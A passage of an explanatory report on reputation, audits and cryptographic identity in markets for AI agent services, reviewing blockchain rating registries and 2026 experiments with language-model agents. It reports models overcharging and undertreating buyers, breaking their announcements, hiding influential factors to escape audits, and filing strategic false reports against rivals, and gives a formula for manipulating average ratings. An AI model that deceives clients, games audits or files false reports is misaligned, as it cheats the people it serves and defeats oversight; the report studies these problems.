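θ > fee/(1 − δ).

With Gatta and colleagues' values of θ = 0.7 and a fee of 0.06, this happens when δ is below about 0.914. The condition is the grim-trigger threshold applied to each additional unit of business. The running example's payoffs again give a threshold of 0.714.

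At δ = 0.9, the paper's formula for very slow-moving reputation implies that theft is profitable only once an agent has more than about 45% of the maximum possible business, because below that level the gain does not cover the re-entry cost of 0.05. A client that always hires the agent with the best record would then be hiring one that is about to disappear with the money.

Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model numerically and measured the share of possible reputations at which theft is profitable. Larger deposits and a higher δ generally reduce this share. If δ is 0.9 and locking up a deposit costs the agent 3% of it per period, the slow-moving formula implies that a deposit of about 8% of the agent's current business removes the incentive to steal at every reputation. But deposits make growth less profitable for honest agents, which then spend less on quality, so a platform has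 reason to keep deposits no larger than deterrence requires.

Their other numerical result is that theft is generally profitable at fewer levels of reputation if the platform forces a caught agent to start again under a new identity than if it lets the agent keep the old one with a lower score. This is because an old identity keeps much of its long record, while a new one in this model attracts only about 1% of the maximum business. A forced reset is a strong punishment only because clients distrust newcomers, and it would benefit a caught agent if clients treated new identities generously.

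In the model, theft always damages the agent's reputation. This assumption fits an agent that steals a client's funds better than one that secretly substitutes a cheaper AI model, because the second agent may keep its good record.

### Half a million identities

Blockchain registries show what happens when identities and ratings are both easy to create. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries: one for agents' identities, one for clients' feedback, and one for independent checks of agents' work, such as re-runs or cryptographic proofs. The checks would be stronger when more value was at risk, ranging from pizza orders at the low end to medical diagnosis at the high end.

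In early 2026, the market had to rely on the first two registries. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) reports that the validation registry was not yet in meaningful use. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues found no working deployment of it on any of the three blockchains they studied.

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on these blockchains from the launch in late January and early February 2026 until May 13. Their sample contains 173,473 identities and about 155,000 ratings. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) report in *AgentValve* that the number of identities had passed 550,000 by October.

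| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Never activated | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
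| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

An identity counts as never activated if its owner never linked it to a file describing the agent. Some of these identities have an innocent explanation, since platforms register them in bulk and pass them on to users. But they do show how little an identity costs to create, and one transaction on Ethereum created 182 identities.

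Most ratings could come from anyone, because the contract accepts ratings from every address except that of the agent's owner, with or without evidence of a purchase. A real client might leave the evidence out, so Xiong and colleagues also looked at payment histories. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had made any transfer of the kind that x402, a payment protocol for software agents, uses for USDC, a digital dollar.

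Manipulating a score is easy because the registry's summary function takes a plain average and accepts almost any number. To move the average of n ratings from m to a target τ, an attacker submits one rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would stop this attack, but the median agent would still need only one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90. On Base such a rating costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent had received payments of $0.70.

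Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils, which are fake identities controlled by one operator, by tracing the wallet that first funded each reviewer and flagging groups with a common source. A common source only suggests a single operator, because a service that funds its customers' wallets could produce the same pattern. In the largest groups, however, reviewers also moved from agent to agent, giving the same scores and labels. The flagged ratings did not always raise agents' scores. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

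If the running example's prices are in dollars, an agent on Base could answer a bad rating with 70 good ones for less than the margin on one job. A rival could ruin an honest agent's score just as cheaply. d is then close to f, so reputation deters nothing, even if the agent keeps its name. The August 2025 draft would have required the rated agent to authorise each reviewer, which would have kept out hostile strangers, but the agent could still have authorised its own Sybils.

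Owners can also transfer an identity along with its record. Friedman and Resnick cite work by Steven Tadelis showing that the chance to sell a good name can keep its owner honest until the owner leaves the market. This would help with agents that plan to cheat on their last job. Transfers also let a buyer acquire trust it has not earned, but the blockchain records each transfer, so clients could discount the record of a transferred identity.

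### Making fake ratings expensive

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry define a scale for each kind of rating, replace the plain average with a median or trimmed mean, limit the weight of any one reviewer, and treat reviewers with a common source of funds as one reviewer. They also recommend tying ratings to a verifiable payment or task, and making a score more expensive to influence when more money depends on it.

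A median stops a single extreme rating from dominating, but an attacker can still outvote the honest reviewers. On Base the average rated agent has only 4.3 ratings, so outvoting them would cost a few cents. Requiring proof of payment helps less than it seems to, because an operator can buy from its own agent and get the money back. The fake sale costs only the transaction fees and any platform commission. With a 5% commission, a fake rating on a job priced at 1.00 would cost at least 0.05.

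*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) focuses on what a rating is evidence of, and proposes a separate record for each type of work, with every entry stating how rigorously the result was checked. In its example, a client needs a security audit of software that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but only automated scanners have checked its ten security tasks. A newer agent has completed 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, judged by expert reviewers. A single overall score would favour the first agent, while separate records would favour the second.

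The proposal would also make it harder for an agent to build a reputation on easy work and then use it to get difficult jobs. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents can inflate their reputations by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A policy engine would use the records to assign jobs, set collateral and tighten checks after a violation.

But separate records make an honest agent a newcomer in each new line of work, so it repeatedly faces a newcomer's disadvantages. Chishti and colleagues suggest larger deposits, restricted first jobs or demonstration tasks, but leave the right balance open. They also acknowledge that agents and their reviewers could collude. The framework is an untested design, so there is no evidence yet about how well it would resist manipulation.

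*AgentValve* limits the money at risk instead of trying to identify fake ratings. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, and a payment can proceed only if chains of trust from the buyer to the seller have enough unused capacity. Suppose honest agents have extended trust of 10 to each of two identities that a dishonest operator controls. The operator can create a thousand more identities and have them trust each other without limit, but honest agents still risk at most 20. Each payment ties up capacity, which becomes available again after a good outcome but is permanently lost after a bad one.

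A malicious buyer could abuse this by leaving bad feedback for honest sellers. The protocol therefore gives buyers capacity only after they have paid honest sellers and rated them positively, so the damage they can do depends on what they have spent. New sellers pay a fee for their first link to a trusted root. In tests on a network built from Ethereum transactions, losses stayed within the limit when attackers used up to 10,000 Sybils.

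This protection works even if nobody can tell which identities are fake, but it depends on honest roots and on agents extending trust carefully. An operator can still work honestly until it earns more trust and then exploit that trust, as in Gatta and colleagues' model. The protection is also expensive for small jobs, because authorising a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21, which could take up the agent's whole margin of 0.20 in the running example.

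### Tying the record to an owner

Defenders of reputation can reply that free identities are a design choice. Gatta and colleagues point out that centralised platforms often verify payment details or business credentials, and can exclude the person or company behind an account. Other markets could charge an entry fee for each new identity.

An entry fee creates the gap between newcomers and veterans without forcing newcomers to sell a worse product. At δ = 0.99, an agent in the running example expects to earn 20 in total. If a new identity costs 10 and earns the full margin from the first job, auditing about 5% of jobs is enough to deter cheating, compared with 26% under the ten-job probation. But an agent needs 50 jobs to earn the fee back, so a specialist that expects only 20 jobs will not enter.

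Differences in wealth make the problem worse. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, players stay for ten periods on average, and money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. A fee large enough to deter the rich from cheating, about 111, excludes the poor, who gain at most 10 from taking part. A refundable deposit excludes fewer honest agents because they get it back, but unlike a fee, it requires somebody trustworthy to decide who forfeits it.

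Verified legal identity avoids the fee but reduces privacy. It is not completely permanent either, because an operator can set up a new company. The cost of doing so acts as an entry fee, which may deter a small seller but not one that can gain thousands from a single round of cheating.

Friedman and Resnick show how cryptography can make names permanent without revealing who owns them. In their scheme, an intermediary issues each participant at most one certificate per market:

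1. The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys and uses the public one as its agent's name.
2. It disguises this key by multiplying it by a random number, and signs the request with a key tied to its legal identity.
3. The intermediary checks that the operator has no earlier certificate for this market, then signs the disguised key without learning what it is.
4. The operator removes the disguise, and the intermediary's signature remains valid for the agent's name.

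Clients can now treat anyone without a certificate as a likely cheat, so honest agents have a strong reason to get one. In the model, this restores full cooperation apart from mistakes. The intermediary must reliably refuse to issue second certificates, and operators must be unable to use other people's identities. The market must also be broad enough that a cheat cannot just move to a neighboring one, although a broader market lets observers connect more of an agent's activities.

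Credentials can certify an agent's particular abilities as well as its uniqueness. Tomašev and colleagues suggest, for example, that a reputable consortium could sign a certificate stating that an agent can translate legal documents. Such certificates could give a newcomer some standing before it has a record, if clients trust the issuer.

All these schemes use cryptography to establish who is selling, or what an issuer has said about the seller, but they do not prove what the seller ran on any job. Signing a certificate is routine, and an operator needs it only once per market, whereas the operator has to pay for a new proof of computation on every job it wants to prove. A market could therefore require cryptographic proof of identity from every seller and still rely on reputation and occasional audits to deter substitution.

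## Do language-model agents respond to reputation as the theory assumes?

A lasting identity and an accurate record deter cheating only if agents act on them. A seller has to recognize that it will lose work later if it cheats now, and clients have to turn away sellers with bad records. Economic theory usually assumes both. In 2026 several groups tested language models in games and simulated markets that bear on these assumptions. The models often followed incentives that somebody spelled out for them, but they made poor use of records of past conduct.

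### Markets where the seller knows best

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested 936 people in markets for credence goods, where only the seller knows what the buyer needs. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) ran nearly the same markets with GPT-5.1 playing every buyer and seller.

Four sellers and four buyers meet for 16 rounds. In each round a buyer's problem is equally likely to be minor or serious, and only the seller can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and cures only minor problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and cures both. A cure is worth 10 to the buyer, who can also stay out of the market and receive 1.60. The experiments vary three rules:

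- With reputation, buyers can recognize sellers from earlier rounds. Each buyer knows only how a seller treated it, so there is no public record.
- With verifiability, buyers see which treatment they received, so a seller cannot give the cheap one and charge for the expensive one. The rules of the game guarantee this, without any cryptographic proof.
- With liability, the seller has to cure the problem.

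A seller who provides the cheap treatment but charges for the expensive one is doing the equivalent of computation substitution. Verifiability prevents this, much as a proof of inference would. But the seller can still misreport by claiming that the buyer needs only the cheap treatment.

Erlei and Meub simulated 15 markets for each condition. They gave some GPT-5.1 sellers no goal and told others to maximize their own payoff. The table covers the conditions without liability. "Undertreated" is the share of serious problems that received the cheap treatment.

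| Rules | Undertreated: people | GPT-5.1, no goal | GPT-5.1, own payoff | Value per round: people | GPT-5.1, no goal | GPT-5.1, own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 73% | 100% | 100% | 12.4 | 10.7 | 10.1 |
| Reputation | 64% | 87% | 100% | 14.2 | 12.7 | 10.8 |
| Verifiability | 53% | 100% | 97% | 15.4 | 11.9 | 11.7 |
| Both | 36% | 99% | 100% | 17.3 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The values account for sellers' costs and are calculated from the reported rates of trade and mistreatment, assuming that half of all problems are serious. The market would create a value of 24 per round if everyone were treated honestly, and 6.4 if no one traded.

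These values differ from the published incomes, which are hard to compare because the mix of problems varied between conditions, apparently by chance. For example, GPT-5.1 sellers that maximized their own payoff undertreated every serious problem with or without reputation, but the published income was 15.2 without reputation and 9.8 with it. The reported prices and profits imply that about 69% of the treated problems were minor without reputation, compared with 48% with it. With equal mixes, reputation raises the value slightly, from 10.1 to 10.8.

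Erlei and Meub report that GPT-5.1 markets were generally more efficient than human markets. But their measure uses a higher baseline for people, because human sellers also received 1.60 when they had no buyers. On the measure in the table, people did better in all four conditions.

Reputation and verifiability both helped people somewhat in these four conditions, but Dulleck and colleagues conclude from the whole experiment that reputation had little influence, verifiability had at best a minor effect, and liability was crucial. Liability also worked for GPT-5.1, although Erlei and Meub tested it only in single-round markets. All buyers took part and sellers solved every problem. Sellers without a fairness goal still overcharged, which moved money from buyers to sellers but wasted nothing. But liability requires someone to establish whether the problem was solved, and a client who orders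 open-ended research often can't do that.

### Buyers who don't punish

Evidence of undertreatment is unusually clear in this game. An honest seller always cures the problem, so a buyer who remains uncured knows that the seller cheated, and the false-alarm rate f is zero.

GPT-5.1 buyers hardly used this evidence. When sellers maximized their own payoff and buyers could recognize them, buyers paid an average of 4.11. They could expect a cure only half the time, for an average gain of 0.89. Staying out would have earned them 1.60, yet they bought in 78% of cases. Human buyers made a similar mistake. When they couldn't see which treatment they received, they earned less per round with reputation (0.94) than without it (1.21).

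The sellers' cheating is easier to reconcile with theory. Everyone knew that the game would end after 16 rounds. A seller has no reason to be honest in the last round, so buyers should expect cheating then whatever the seller did before. That removes the reward for honesty in round 15, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theory therefore predicts that reputation will not help in this game, and reputation's failure here doesn't show that it would fail in a market with no known end.

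In the eight GPT-5.1 conditions in the table, the price-focused buyers chose sellers who advertised the expensive treatment at average prices between 3.94 and 5.49, below the 6 it cost to provide. A seller who treated a serious problem honestly at these prices would have lost money. Klein and Leffler's argument requires prices high enough that honest sellers have a profit to lose.

The running example shows how much inattentive buyers matter. Suppose clients learn of every substitution at once, but only a fraction φ of them read the record. The others pay 1.00 regardless. An agent that cheats on every job earns 0.70 on the first and an average of (1 − φ) × 0.70 on each later one, compared with 0.20 for honest work. Honesty pays only if

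φ ≥ 0.714/δ.

At δ = 0.9, reputation deters the agent only if at least 79% of clients read the record. Greater patience lowers this threshold only to 71%. If more than about 29% of clients choose on price alone, reputation cannot deter the agent, however long it expects to stay in business.

### Strangers with a public record

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a form of reputation closer to a public record. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by not cooperating, but all would do better if everyone cooperated. The researchers prompted each model to maximize its own points.

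In the repeated versions, another round followed with probability 0.8, and players saw the results of the last three rounds. A score of 0 means payoffs were as low as if nobody had cooperated, and 1 means they were the same as if everyone had. The last column shows the score after simulated selection, in which the more successful models became more common.

| Arrangement | What it adds | Average score | After selection |
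|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; the game is played once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same partners meet again | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Simple reputation | New partners each round, with a record of their recent games | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Detailed reputation | The record also covers former partners' games | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | Players can let a third party choose for them under published rules | 0.70 | 1.00 |
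| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Full cooperation is an equilibrium in every case except when the game is played once with no added arrangement. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the honesty threshold from earlier is δ = 0.5, well below the 0.8 used in the study. Yet reputation closed only about a quarter of the gap between no arrangement and full cooperation, and a more detailed record made the result worse.

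Tewolde and colleagues also varied δ, the chance of another round, between 0.7 and 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma. Under reputation, models cooperated more when δ was lower, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Under repetition, δ made little difference. The models' cooperation therefore did not depend on future losses in the way the theory describes.

The models punished defection: they defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, so a good record brought little reward. Part of this difference may be due to timing, because players without a history appear at the start of the game, before anyone has seen a defection.

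In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts work better because they state directly how an action changes a player's payoff. With reputation, a model has to interpret a history, predict what it means and decide how to respond. The players also had no way to agree on what counted as good conduct. Tewolde adds that the experiment compared particular designs and that other forms of reputation could do better.

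A market for paid work avoids one of these difficulties. In CoopEval, a player who punishes a defector by defecting also damages its own record, and the simple version doesn't show why it defected. A client that refuses to hire a cheat protects its own money without damaging its record. The scores may therefore underestimate what a rating system could achieve among buyers who understand it.

### Honest about not cooperating

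A record can make agents more truthful without making them behave better. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose what to do. They all learned what the others had done, gave each other trust scores from 1 to 5, and saw their own scores when planning the next round. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, with 20 trials per condition.

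No model was consistently honest. GPT-5.2 broke 15% of its announcements in one game and 97% in another. Claude's rate ranged from 0% to 62%, and Llama's from 10% to 99%. The table shows how two of the games developed when all five agents used the same model. In the diner's dilemma, the players split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish. In the public goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a shared fund.

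| Game and model | Announcements broken, first round | Last round | Average payoff, first round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 | 90% | 92% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Diner's dilemma, Claude | 100% | 21% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Diner's dilemma, Llama | 96% | 98% | 2.96 | 3.00 |
| Public goods, GPT-5.2 | 97% | 5% | 5.12 | 5.03 |
| Public goods, Claude | 100% | 8% | 5.00 | 6.07 |
| Public goods, Llama | 89% | 90% | 5.99 | 5.21 |

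In the diner's dilemma, the payoff would be 3.00 with full cooperation and 2.00 with none. In the public goods game, it would be 7.50 and 5.00. Only Claude in the public goods game became both more truthful and clearly more cooperative. GPT-5.2 became honest in that game by announcing that it would contribute almost nothing. In the diner's dilemma, Claude kept ordering the expensive dish but started to announce it. Llama announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so nearly all its broken announcements helped the group.

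Truthful announcements would still be valuable to a client. If an agent in the running example admits that it will run the cheap model, the client can pay less or go elsewhere. But the trade then creates only 0.40 in value, compared with 0.70 for honest work on the large model.

In mixed groups, some agents could exploit others. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent earned an average of 0.82 among four GPT-5.2 agents, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. These gaps lasted for all ten rounds, although the Llama agent saw every broken announcement. The pattern depends on the group's composition, since Llama was ahead by 2.85 when two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents.

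### Misunderstanding or strategy

An agent may cheat because it has worked out that cheating is more profitable, or because it hasn't understood that honesty would be. A market designer may be able to reduce the second kind of cheating with clearer rules, but can reduce the first only by changing the incentives.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two most directly in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. They asked models to rate, from 0 to 1, how much each part of a question had influenced their answers. An auditor can check a rating by changing that part of the question and seeing whether the answer changes. The auditor can check only some parts, and the penalty is the squared difference between the rating and the test result.

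Suppose changing one part would alter the answer half the time, and the auditor tests that change three times. A truthful report of 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.083, because the test results vary by chance, while a report of zero has an expected penalty of 0.333. Honesty is therefore better if the auditor picks parts at random. But if the auditor concentrates on the parts the model reports as important, a report of zero avoids the check and the penalty.

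In a simulation, an agent that calculated its best response hid 37% of the influential parts under the second rule and none under random checks. Using 10% of the audits for checks that ignored the report restored about 98% truthful reporting.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then gave five real models, three Qwen and two DeepSeek, a menu of possible reports. When the menu listed each report's expected payoff, the models nearly always hid everything under the first rule and told the truth under random checks. When the prompt only described the audit rule, they told the truth much less often and responded only weakly when the rule changed. They could follow a stated incentive but often failed to work it out from the rule. In a longer version with feedback after each round, behavior moved in the predicted direction, though less sharply.

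The GPT-5.1 buyers appear to have had the same difficulty. In single-round markets with verifiability, sellers told to maximize their own payoff charged an average of 5 for the cheap treatment and 9 for the expensive one. Both prices gave a margin of 3, so these sellers had no reason to choose the wrong treatment, but no buyer went to them. Sellers without a goal charged 4 and 7, and all the buyers went to them, even though these prices made the cheap treatment more profitable whatever the buyer's problem was.

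Other behavior looks more deliberate. In the diner's dilemma, nearly all of GPT-5.2's breaches appeared in its private plans, which listed one dish to announce and another to order. In a game where someone had to volunteer for the group's benefit, fewer than 5% of its breaches appeared in the plan. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan is generated text and may not reflect the computation behind the decision.

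The prompts may also have encouraged the breaches. They included separate questions about what the agent intended to do and what it would announce, and an instruction to maximize its outcome. They did not specify how many rounds would follow, so the agent had no stated reason to protect its reputation. The experiment shows that these models break their announcements when nothing in the prompt discourages it, but not that they would do so with a valuable business to lose.

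### Agents that report one another

A market could also let agents police each other, if they reported honestly. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this over 15 rounds in three simulated settings, where agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots or fished in a shared lake. Agents could report rivals for breaking the rules, and a successful report removed the rival from the simulation.

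Half of each population was well behaved. The other half was either models trained on insecure code and bad advice unrelated to these settings, or models given aggressive prompts. Most experiments used Qwen3-Next-80B.

When any report led to removal, the agents trained on bad data filed false reports against well-behaved rivals in the first two settings, where losing any competitor helped them. In the fishery, they mostly reported agents that were overfishing, since overfishing hurt them too. This difference suggests that they filed false reports strategically more than out of confusion, though no one had trained them to misuse reports.

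Ye and Steinhardt then added a small language model to check reports, and gave each reporter a reputation equal to

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f),

where v counts its accurate reports and f here counts its false ones. The system checks an accused agent only when the reputations of its accusers add up to at least 2/3. A reporter can exploit this rule by mixing true and false reports. If it files two false reports for every accurate one, its reputation falls toward 1/3 but never below it. Two of its reports are then always enough to trigger a check. An agent that sells inference could protect its ratings in much the same way, by mixing honest and substituted work.

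The proposed remedy makes each false report count more than the last. With a penalty factor of 3, the first counts as 3, the second as 6, and so on. After ten accurate and ten false reports, a reporter's reputation is 0.07, compared with 0.52 under the original formula.

But an honest reporter that sometimes makes mistakes faces the same penalties. One that is wrong 5% of the time would have a reputation of about 0.38 after 400 reports and 0.20 after 1,000. A 15-round simulation is too short to show this decline. As with the permanent loss from false alarms, good agents eventually lose their standing through errors they can't avoid. A longer-running system would need to stop counting old mistakes or allow for a normal error rate.

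In 10 of 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent, the escalating version separated good agents from bad ones over 15 rounds better than checking every report did. It also used less computation for checks in eight. These results support combining reputation with occasional checks, but they measure how well the system finds and removes bad agents. They do not show that the threat of a bad reputation made any agent behave better.

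### Prompts, model versions and operators

Changing the prompt affected the GPT-5.1 sellers much more than either reputation or verifiability did. When Erlei and Meub told sellers to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, undertreatment fell below 5% in all four conditions. When sellers were told to maximize the combined payoff, it was at most 12.5%. On the same measure as before, markets under these two prompts created between 20 and 23 per round, compared with 10 to 13 under the other two.

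Sellers that maximized the combined payoff lost money without verifiability, so no business could run them for long. Fair sellers did better, earning 0.85 per round with verifiability but no reputation, while sellers that maximized their own payoff earned 0.54. All the sellers in each market had the same goal, so this comparison doesn't show that a fair seller could survive against selfish rivals, especially when buyers choose mainly on price.

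The operator writes the seller's prompt, and clients usually can't see it. An operator that wants to cheat can remove the sentence about fairness. It can also leave the model out of the decision by having a router send some requests to a cheaper model. Experiments on language models are therefore weak evidence of whether an operator will substitute computations. They are more informative about agents that decide for themselves what to report and agents that buy on behalf of others. If buying agents behave like GPT-5.1 in these markets, even a perfectly rational operator has little reason to avoid a bad record.

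Behavior also differs between generations of models. In CoopEval's games without any added arrangement, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four dilemmas, while the newer models almost never did. GPT-4o also gained much less from mediation and contracts than they did. Newer models may be closer to the self-interested players of economic theory, but they were still not good at using reputation. None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra or its successors, and a model that reasons better about long-run consequences could behave quite differently as a buyer or seller.

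None of the experiments compares reputation with cryptographic verification directly. In the credence-goods markets, verifiability gives buyers information similar to what a proof would provide, but it is free and never fails. CoopEval's contracts rely on free, perfect knowledge of what each player did. Ye and Steinhardt's checks come from a language model that can make mistakes. A direct test would have the same agents sell the same inference jobs under public ratings, random audits and cryptographic proofs, charge the market for each mechanism, and measure substitution and lost trade. It would also have to run long enough, with no announced end, for sellers to have future business worth protecting.
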